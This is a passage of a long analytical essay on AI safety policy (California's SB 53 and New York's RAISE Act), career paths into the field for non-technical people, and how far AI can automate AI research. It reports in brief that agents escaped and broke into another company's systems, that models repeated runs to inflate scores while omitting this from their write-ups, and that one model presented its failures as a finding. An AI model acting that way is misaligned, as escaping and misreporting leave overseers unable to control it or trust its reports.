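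### Weak rules and premature rules

A law can also do harm by being too weak. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the safety and liability provisions of SB 53. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic told investors that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, which is about $1 million every 16 minutes. A developer could easily afford to ignore the law, although a public lawsuit might harm it more than the fine.

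Weak laws may also limit how strict later laws are. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill than California's SB 53, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After SB 53 became law, Governor Hochul had a milder model to follow, and the final RAISE Act has maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls it "narrower and less punitive" than the earlier version. Hochul might have weakened the bill anyway, since she objected to its vagueness and the industry opposed it, but California's compromise at least made that easier.

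The opposite mistake is to act before anyone knows what to require. New York's original bill covered developers based on how much computing power and money they spent on training. Amendments replaced this with a revenue test before the law took effect. Singer and colleagues call this problem an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may lock in bad policies and late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. They think SB 53 eases the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that later laws can use. They also want California to improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of the people who wrote or advised on their report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or Coefficient Giving, so their assessment isn't wholly independent.

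Luke Muehlhauser once worried that bad laws are hard to repeal. New York changed its law within about three months of Governor Hochul signing it, so at least some laws can be changed quickly. But that change made the law milder, and nobody has yet shown that a state can tighten one as quickly. Hochul has said that New York could also require safeguards such as a kill switch, which would be a useful test of how quickly a state can tighten a law.

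Waiting also has drawbacks. When OpenAI's agents escaped, no American law required a developer to get approval before training or testing a dangerous model. SB 53 was in force but did not prevent the escape. A stricter law might have prevented it, or might have required the wrong precautions, but having no law would not have stopped the agents either.

### Exaggeration and conflicts of interest

Poor advocacy can make officials less willing to listen to later warnings. Some of FAR.AI's interviewees already found the field's public voices too extreme, and the industry has used the same complaint. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to frighten governments into passing rules that would hurt its smaller competitors.

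Anthropic's donation to Public First makes this charge easier to repeat. A voter who learns that an AI company paid for advertisements about the dangers of AI has some reason to be suspicious. But the charge is weak against the laws Anthropic has supported, because they apply to Anthropic too and SB 53 spares small developers. It would be stronger against a future law requiring tests that only the richest companies could afford.

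Claiming too much credit is another risk. Before the midterms, industry groups said that safety groups were preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused. The results followed party lines so closely that a group that now tells donors its advertisements decided the election will deserve that criticism. Campaigning on a narrower issue is also risky, because an advocate who wins support by talking about electricity bills may lose it when a developer offers to pay the bills. Campaigns can instead talk openly about the larger danger, as one Montana advertisement did in the autumn when it showed Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

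There is little direct evidence about how much credibility the field has lost. Polls measure how worried people are about AI, but people can become more worried while trusting those who warned them less. Technical researchers can also damage their own credibility. If a company announces that its safeguards work and its agents then break into another company's systems, the next technical assurance is less persuasive.

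### Warnings that encouraged new developers

The most serious charge is that warnings about AI helped create the companies now racing to build it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman said that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He may have enjoyed teasing a critic, but he gave the same reasoning in the 2015 email, when he had no such motive. Anthropic's founders in turn wanted a safer developer than OpenAI.

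Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and some people who share its fears about AI want it to stop advancing the technology. Geoffrey Irving told the journalist Sigal Samuel that AI progress should stop now, starting with Anthropic or OpenAI acting alone. He accepted that a pause by one company could not last long but called it the right first step. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, was glad that Amodei had proposed slowing down but complained that Amodei seemed to be waiting for others to go first.

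The usual defence of the warnings is that somebody would have built these systems anyway. Chips were getting faster, academics were making progress with neural networks, and Google had the money and the researchers. The warnings may have brought the race forward by some years, or only changed who took part in it. They also persuaded people to study alignment and led officials to set up institutes. Without the warnings, companies might have reached the same point later, with far fewer people working on safety.

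The defence that rivals were already close has to apply equally to technical work, as a reply to Richard Ngo's charge that alignment researchers sped up AI. Someone who uses it to excuse RLHF can't also condemn the public warnings for starting the race. Both kinds of work contributed to the race, often together, because warnings gave founders a motive and researchers then gave their companies a product.

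This harm is also harder to undo than a bad law, which a legislature can amend, because a warning cannot be withdrawn once it has persuaded somebody to start a company that now employs thousands of people. The danger is probably smaller with investors today, since they already pay attention to AI, but it remains with governments. An adviser who tells a defence ministry that the first country to build very powerful AI will dominate the others may frighten it into agreeing to slow down, or into building faster.

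## How do people without machine-learning skills enter the field, and what stops them?

Warning a government without frightening it into a race takes years of experience in government, which few people in AI safety have. Some people with that experience are trying to join the field and cannot get in. In 2026 two career-changers published a pair of interview studies on why. Both were looking for generalist work, which means operations, organisation-building or research and programme management. One had run operations for small companies, and the other had led technology teams.

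### What employers said

For the first study, the two approached about 20 organisations and obtained seven interviews and one written answer. These came from about seven people, because one person was interviewed twice. Most worked in governance or field-building, not technical research.

Four contributors said that they mostly filled generalist jobs through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. They might approach someone they had met at a conference or take a departing colleague's recommendation. When they advertised a job, they often got few applications, or applicants who did not know the field well enough.

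They had also stopped trusting written applications, because anyone can now write a fluent one with a language model. Research on online freelancing supports this complaint. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) finds that a tailored proposal used to be a credible sign of ability, and that language models have disrupted that signal. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied a freelance platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Their letters matched the job advertisements better, but the correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback fell by 52%, and employers relied more on work histories. The effect may differ for permanent jobs at charities. But career-changers have the most to lose from such a shift, because their work history is what AI safety employers find hardest to interpret.

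Employers disagreed about what to look for first. Some screened for commitment to reducing AI risk, because they thought they could teach a committed person the rest. Others screened for professional competence, and argued that anyone willing to do this work for the salary offered had already shown some commitment. An experienced hospital manager who has just begun reading about AI might pass one employer's first screening and fail another's. The interviewers also suspected that employers mistake ignorance of the field's vocabulary for a lack of concern about AI risk.

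One contributor from a small, established research organisation saw no shortage. The organisation had solved its latest operations problem by hiring someone through a referral. Other organisations may still have a shortage, since an employer with good contacts has little reason to find out how candidates outside its network fare.

The interviewers admitted that their own job searches made them likely to see a gap, and they had started with the idea that generalists needed their own fellowships. A sample of seven people is too small to show how common these problems are. The finding about referrals is the most convincing, because employers had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

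### What experienced applicants said

The second study added 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to join the field and seven with people who run organisations or match candidates to jobs. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as law, government, technology and communications. Thirteen people called moving into the field the most complicated career change they had made.

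One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including a work trial and two tests that took eight hours in total. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who was unfamiliar with their earlier submission. A third, with ten years of product management experience, was told to prove their initiative by building something, but nobody could tell them what to build. Seven felt they could no longer keep investing in the move, and five had started their own projects instead.

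Most of these professionals came forward after the first study appeared, so people frustrated by their job search were probably more likely to take part. The interviewers also did not separate those who had found jobs from those still looking. The interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often experienced people succeed.

The study's rough estimate of wasted effort is still useful. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, 1,996 of the 2,000 hours go into unsuccessful applications. Even if 90% of the applicants let AI do nearly all the work, the other 50 spend about 200 hours in total.

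### Why employers reject people they say they need

One organisation in the second study received 670 applications for a single job. A hiring manager elsewhere said at least 20 candidates in each round looked ready to advance. Others found that people with impressive CVs did badly in work trials and that a candidate with a less obvious background excelled.

A hypothetical example shows how employers and applicants can both be telling the truth. Suppose 500 people apply and five of them would do the job well. A quick CV screen passes 80% of the good candidates and 10% of the rest, leaving four good candidates among about 54 people. If the employer interviews 20 of these, chosen at random, it will meet 1.5 good candidates on average. It will conclude that good applicants are rare, while the three or four good candidates it never met will conclude that nobody wants their skills. If half the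 people whom colleagues recommend are good, four recommendations will produce two good candidates on average, more than the 20 interviews did. Referrals save the employer time, but they exclude people who know nobody in the field.

Employers may also be looking for more senior people than many of those who apply. The employers BlueDot spoke to wanted people who needed little supervision, but many of the rejected applicants are juniors. One reader of a career-changer's account attributed the whole puzzle to too many applicants and too little money. That may be right about junior posts, but it doesn't explain why senior ones stay empty.

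Some employers also reject senior people because they misread their backgrounds. Several people told a public health official with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. The official replied that public health workers constantly have to act on new problems with too little information. Three organisations in the second study admitted that they struggled to judge credentials from outside the field.

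Employers often judge commitment by the courses people have taken, the events they have attended and what they have read. But good senior managers rarely have much free time, as *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* (effective altruism) points out. A test of commitment that takes dozens of spare hours may therefore exclude the people employers find hardest to recruit.

Some community-builders defend employers' caution. Several employers said a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, but one community-builder doubted this was possible without a lot of individual mentoring. Some employers have tried hiring outsiders and regretted it. A strong record elsewhere does not show that someone will share an organisation's way of thinking, and an employee who understands only one job is hard to promote. These are good reasons to test outsiders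 carefully, but they don't justify rejecting them on their CVs alone. Leaving a post empty also does harm, which is easy to overlook because nobody has made a visible mistake.

One interviewee suggested learning from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took one national assessment of writing, analysis and communication, which every federal agency recognised, and then had two paid years to see whether the work suited them. A shared test could spare AI safety applicants from repeating similar exercises for each employer. But the fellowship served a single government, and AI safety organisations would first have to agree on what to test.

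### Are generalists the field's biggest gap?

Kairos and Constellation attribute the shortage of generalists to the lack of a clear route into these jobs. A would-be researcher can take an introductory course, learn machine-learning engineering at ARENA, do a supervised project through SPAR, get into MATS and then apply for a junior research job. Each step is competitive, but the applicant knows what comes next and gains something to show employers. A would-be generalist typically runs a university AI safety group and hopes a field-building organisation will notice them.

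The two organisations count about 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026, and about seven fellowships for non-research work, with around 300. They also estimate that a few thousand people work as researchers and a few hundred in non-research jobs, so the number of fellows in each group is roughly proportional to the number of existing jobs. The difference in fellowship places does not by itself show that generalists lack training.

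They argue more broadly that the field now has more good technical and policy ideas than people who can carry them out, so another researcher adds less than before, especially one outside the most talented tenth. They also argue that donors are about to offer more money, which nobody can use well without people to design and run projects. Someone who thinks researchers still have no workable way to align very capable AI will reject the first claim.

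The interviewers offered other explanations. The shortage might appear only when somebody leaves and end once a referral fills the post. The difficult route into the field might also be a useful way to select people for work that comes with little guidance. The available evidence is stronger for a shortage of some generalists, particularly senior ones, than for the claim that this is the field's biggest gap.

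Kairos and Constellation responded with a residency for 15 to 30 people, which ran from June to August 2026. Each resident was to run a project, such as organising a conference or building a recruitment system for small organisations. The organisers hoped that most residents who wanted a job would find one within 12 months, so full results are not due until summer 2027. A programme for newcomers may do little to ease the shortage of people with long experience.

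There is no standard route into the field, so people improvise. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026) describes a freelance web designer's six months of volunteering, studying and going to events. She redesigned one AI safety organisation's events page and another's whole website, and by June had promising leads but no paid contract. Advisers had repeatedly told her to write in public. A hiring manager who replied doubted this advice and thought applicants should instead show they could do the job they wanted. In *15 unconventional ways I used my generalist background*, a former school principal describes doing roughly that by offering weekly coaching to the director of an AI safety organisation. The principal found a full-time job in the field after about a year.

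### Entry programmes and their results

There are more formal routes into policy work. The Horizon Fellowship places people who know about AI, biotechnology or other new technology in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), applicants need no policy experience, and former fellows include historians, lawyers and doctors. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews and complete a short paid work test. Horizon trains those it selects part-time for about three months and helps them find a host. It pays fellows a base salary of $130,000 and senior fellows, who typically have 12 or more years' experience, at least $190,000.

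GovAI, a London-based research institute, runs three-month fellowships in which fellows complete a supervised research project. *GovAI's Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 18,000 applications and 81 fellows that year, or about 220 applications per place. In 2026 GovAI added an "Applied Track" for people with experience in areas such as operations, communications or fundraising, who complete a non-research project. It also offers would-be founders a one-year salaried position and $150,000 in seed funding.

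Introductory courses are easier to fit around a job. BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance* course takes about 40 hours over six days or six weeks and includes live small-group discussions.

Several sources report what people did after a fellowship or course. *Where do AI safety fellows go* examines the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who took part in nine fellowships, most of which focused on research. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives a figure for BlueDot's graduates.

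| Programme | People counted | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | Alumni | Over 90% moved into full-time policy or government jobs |
| GovAI fellowships | Alumni one year later | About 60% had a longer-term job in AI governance |
| Nine fellowships, including GovAI's | 647 alumni found on LinkedIn | About 80% worked in AI safety |
| BlueDot courses | Graduates | 25% reported an "impactful" job within six months |

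These percentages measure different things. Horizon's includes work on biotechnology and other subjects, while GovAI's leaves out alumni who work on AI safety outside governance. BlueDot's relies on graduates' own opinions of their jobs, and some graduates may already have been close to getting such a job.

The LinkedIn figure is the least certain. The analyst judged by eye who worked in AI safety, and estimated that the 647 profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni. People who left the field may be less likely to list an AI safety fellowship. If none of the missing alumni worked in AI safety, the true share of alumni in the field would be 27–40%. The analyst also estimated that about 30 of the 647 worked at leading AI developers but not on their safety teams.

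About 11% of the 647 fellows did another fellowship afterwards. That could mean fellowships often fail to lead to jobs, or that some people need six months of support instead of three.

Surveys have a similar weakness. *Where do MATS alumni go?* draws on answers from 123 alumni and warns that engaged and successful people were much more likely to respond.

Even complete records would not show how much a programme helped, because selective programmes choose people who would probably do well anyway. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 60% of fellows and 45% of those applicants found work in the field, the fellowship's effect would be about 15 percentage points, not 60. None of these sources includes that comparison.

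### A civil servant's route

A US civil servant who has spent 14 years in public health, manages eight people and has never trained an AI model could take the BlueDot course without leaving their job, since it takes six or seven hours a week for six weeks. It would teach them the main arguments and introduce them to people in the field. But BlueDot has more than 6,000 alumni, so the course would not distinguish them from many other applicants.

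The civil servant would also need something to show employers. Going by the hiring manager's advice, they could do a small piece of the work they want to be paid for, such as a memo on how New York's new AI office should sort critical incident reports, using what health agencies have learned from disease reports. An employer could judge that memo without knowing what the civil servant's old job title meant.

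Horizon has two programmes that might suit people with government or policy experience better than its main fellowship. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026) describes the first, a part-time online programme for experienced policy professionals who want to move into AI. It can also help mid-career people who need money and contacts for a transition of 3 to 12 months. The second, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible.

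Timing could be a serious obstacle. The 2026 deadlines for these two programmes and the main fellowship fell in June, July and August, so someone who starts looking in December has missed all three. People who applied to the main fellowship in August 2026 will start work in the summer of 2027, which is a long wait for anyone who expects very powerful AI by 2028.

Meanwhile, people without machine-learning skills could apply for jobs directly. Because so many employers hire through referrals, an hour talking to a former colleague who now works on AI policy might help more than another written application. A work test would give them a fairer chance than a CV, provided it tested the right skills. One candidate in the second study found that the test focused on different skills from those in the job description.

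Money is another obstacle. Volunteering suits people with savings or a partner's income, and leaving a secure job for a 12-month fellowship is risky. A company that needs help complying with AI rules might hire the civil servant sooner and pay more. One senior professional in a similar position had considered this kind of corporate work but thought it would do less good.

The civil servant may not have to leave government. Employers are short of people who understand both AI and how agencies work, and this person already understands agencies, which takes longer to learn. They could transfer to a government team that handles AI and use that knowledge there, without having to persuade a small non-profit that 14 years in public health count as relevant experience. Their agency, or another one, would need to have such a team with a vacancy.

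## Will AI that does AI research make non-technical skills more valuable?

Learning how government agencies work takes years, so someone changing careers has reason to ask whether that knowledge will still be useful as AI improves. Some people in the field expect it to become more useful. They reason that machine-learning researchers have been scarce because few people could design and code experiments, and AI is now taking over both tasks. Somebody will still have to choose which results to act on, persuade a legislature, negotiate with a rival country and sign the order that halts a dangerous project. If AI makes research easier but not this other work, a shortage of people to do the other work will increasingly limit the field's progress.

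Thomas Kwa of METR applies similar logic on a smaller scale, in an analysis of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. Suppose the researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and more of one cannot make up for less of the other. Even instantaneous coding would then at most double their output, because the other half would take as long as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. "Everything else" includes planning and interpreting experiments, so the work AI leaves to people may be just as technical as the work it takes over.

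### When would non-technical recruits gain?

A version of the formula used earlier to compare headcounts shows what the argument requires. Suppose the value of the field's work is proportional to √(*T* × *N*), where *T* and *N* are the amounts of technical and non-technical work. McAleese's 2025 figures give starting values of about 600 and 500. The table shows what happens to the value of one more non-technical recruit if AI multiplies the amount of technical work by ten:

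| What AI does | Value compared with one more technical recruit | Value compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 times | Same |
| Makes each researcher ten times as productive | 1.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Does the work of 5,400 extra researchers | 12 times | 3.2 times |
| Does the work of 5,400 extra researchers and 4,500 extra non-technical staff | 1.2 times | Same |

AI that does AI research would make non-technical recruits much more valuable relative to technical ones only if it replaces researchers and is much slower to take over non-technical work. If AI instead makes researchers faster, new researchers benefit from it too, so both kinds of recruit become more valuable and their relative value stays the same. If AI replaces researchers and non-technical staff to the same extent, non-technical recruits gain no advantage.

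### What employers expected in late 2025

The people MATS interviewed expected their organisations to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They thought their organisations would by then place more value on research taste (the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing), strategic judgement, skill with people and the ability to direct AI systems.

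On some teams, senior engineers already got much more out of AI tools than juniors did, because they noticed when the code was badly designed and told the AI how to fix it. Juniors often accepted the code as it was, and somebody had to rewrite it later. Automation had therefore raised the standard for human programmers. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who invent new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments.

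Much of this forecast favours experienced researchers over inexperienced ones, which is different from favouring non-technical people. But MATS also found growing demand for people who manage projects across organisations or turn technical findings into policy. Its governance interviewees said that much of what a policy adviser knows, such as when to raise an issue and how to work with both parties, cannot be learned by reading alone. An AI system trained largely on text may therefore have trouble learning it too.

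A reader asked how well a similar report from 2024 had held up. The interviewer replied that nobody had formally checked, but his impression was that its categories of researcher were still sound, though the emphasis had shifted. Employers' forecasts are useful evidence of how they plan to hire, but weaker evidence of what AI will be able to do.

### How much AI research can AI do?

By autumn 2026, AI was considerably speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed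 the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for the pace of AI progress to double, researchers must work much more than twice as fast. Better models come from more training compute as well as better methods. If compute is not growing any faster, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast to achieve that improvement in methods. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

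She compares this to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes in the rest of the world, which treats AI as a tool rather than a replacement. In her model, ten times as much labour also makes an extra chip about three times as useful for research. Computing power, rather than any kind of human labour, could therefore be the scarce resource that gains the most value from automation.

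In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI can also choose the experiments. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, did all the coding. Each attempt could use one H100, a chip widely used for AI, for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and could not use AI to plan or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each problem was the standard.

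Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An efficiency of 2 means reaching the same score with half the computing time. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, had doubled only about every 15 months.

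These results make it less likely that experimental judgement will remain a human speciality. But Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, so they did not test whether a model can pick one worth solving. Their tasks also came with a quick, reliable score. When they withheld it on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. An AI classifier found no truly new components in the models' 540 submissions or in the experts' submissions.

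Inventing a method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models had to match the gain from a training technique in a recent paper that neither had seen. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much the model's method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did not fully match the human method either.

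Both of the original models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. A manager who received such a report would have to pay somebody to check all of it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found similar weaknesses when agents spent six days on each of two unpublished research questions. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. The agents were poor judges of what was good enough to publish and had trouble abandoning approaches that weren't working.

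The two Epoch AI results may understate what AI can do now, because they come from models that developers had already replaced by the time of publication. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. That is the company's own count, and the few decisions people still made could include the most important ones. Still, the figure makes it seem unlikely that research judgement will remain exclusive to humans.

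The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew a stronger conclusion in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In the table's terms, AI would then replace researchers. Extending several recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and a fuller model, adjusted to fit METR's finding, gave February 2027.

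Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such rapid acceleration by November at under 4%. The new forecast accounts for the surprise, but its biggest single source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have good reason to expect further automation soon, but much less reason to trust a forecast for a particular month.

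### Could non-technical work become cheap too?

AI also drafts memos, compares statutes and schedules events. Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would set for an employee. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that needed judgement. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding.

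Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. But it had already removed making basic charts from the test because AI could usually do it in one try. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as AI reaches the required standard on each.

Policy research shows the same division between carrying out a study and choosing what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI-designed studies in political economy with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. A junior policy analyst who tests other people's ideas may therefore be as exposed to automation as a junior machine-learning engineer.

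These results give little support to the idea that AI will take over technical work and then stop. They suggest that a task is easier for AI when somebody has defined it and can check the answer quickly. Coding often fits that description, which is a reason to expect it to become cheap sooner than persuasion. Processing reimbursements does too, although it requires no knowledge of machine learning.

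### Who checks automated alignment research?

AI that does alignment research could make some technical people more valuable. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) expects AI to automate alignment experiments early, because they need much the same abilities as research on making AI more powerful. Deciding what "aligned" should mean and how to measure it is harder to automate, since there is no quick test of whether an answer is right. Good measurements would matter more with thousands of automated experiments, because a wrong measure would lead them all to pursue the wrong goal, like the boat in Coast Runners.

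Even experienced researchers often disagree about which alignment projects are worth doing. Anthropic built a benchmark, TASTE, from 92 pairs of research proposals on which safety researchers had stated a preference. Although Anthropic looked for cases where the researchers agreed, it estimates that other researchers would share those preferences only about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts may also be wrong about which project would succeed, so a model that matched their preferences perfectly could still choose badly.

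A person who checks this research needs to understand it well enough to notice a misleading write-up, which a press officer or programme manager cannot do without training. If people need to check automated alignment work before a developer relies on it, experienced alignment researchers could be the most valuable recruits for a time, the opposite of what the original argument predicts. AI will probably help with the checking, but somebody would then have to decide whether to trust that AI.

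### Tasks AI can do and roles people must hold

An AI system may be able to do every task in a job without being able to hold the position. It can draft a treaty and write an inspector's report, but a state has to ratify the treaty, and the law gives a human inspector the power to enter a building. A court can also punish an inspector who takes a bribe. People accept decisions by states and inspectors partly because they know whom to appeal to, dismiss or sue.

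METR's assessment of Anthropic is technical research that is useful because of METR's independence as well as its analysis. A model could have analysed the same data, but Anthropic's competitors and regulators would have had little reason to believe a report written by Anthropic's own model. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the report's conclusions depended on the redacted material.

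Independent assessors also need access, which Anthropic granted voluntarily. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) found that evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases, and that the new transparency laws did not focus on such research. AI can suggest what a better law should require, but legislators still have to pass it and officials have to make a company comply.

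Somebody also has to decide what the evidence means for a company's promises. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra thinks, based on METR's report, that Anthropic has already met it. More analysis could narrow that disagreement, but a person with authority over the company must decide whether to act.

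This is the best version of the case for non-technical skills, but it applies to fewer jobs than it seems to. A state will have one governor however much AI there is, but a governor with a capable AI assistant may need fewer advisers. Most operations and policy jobs consist largely of tasks that AI might take over. Personal trust may protect some of these jobs, because officials who receive a lot of AI-written text, like employers who receive AI-written job applications, could rely more on people they know.

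A person can also keep a role after losing control of its decisions. Taxes are still collected in the King's name, and the Uber safety driver was legally responsible for a car that software was driving. An official who approves AI recommendations too quickly to understand them would be in a similar position. Keeping a person in the role protects the public only if that person has the time, knowledge and power to refuse.

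### What if very powerful AI arrives in 2027?

Any advantage for non-technical staff could be brief. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task and able to automate all white-collar work. If they are right, the period in which AI can replace researchers but not policy analysts might last only months, and faster automation of AI research would shorten it.

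Slow institutional work could also come too late to help. Someone who begins a Horizon Fellowship in the summer of 2027 might still be learning how a congressional office works when a company builds the first superhuman AI researcher. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate would not constrain that company.

But short timelines are not a good argument for retraining as a machine-learning researcher, which also takes years and leads to work that AI is taking over. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and both require people who can negotiate and enforce them. If their forecast is right, people who already have authority, relevant expertise or the trust of those in power have an advantage, because newcomers, technical or not, would have little time to acquire them.

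The forecasters could also be wrong again, in either direction. If automation stalls because models cannot invent methods or report honestly on their own work, researchers and institutions will have longer to prepare. A civil servant who moves to a government AI team in 2027 would have several years to use what they know, and would have given up much less than someone who left a career to learn programming.
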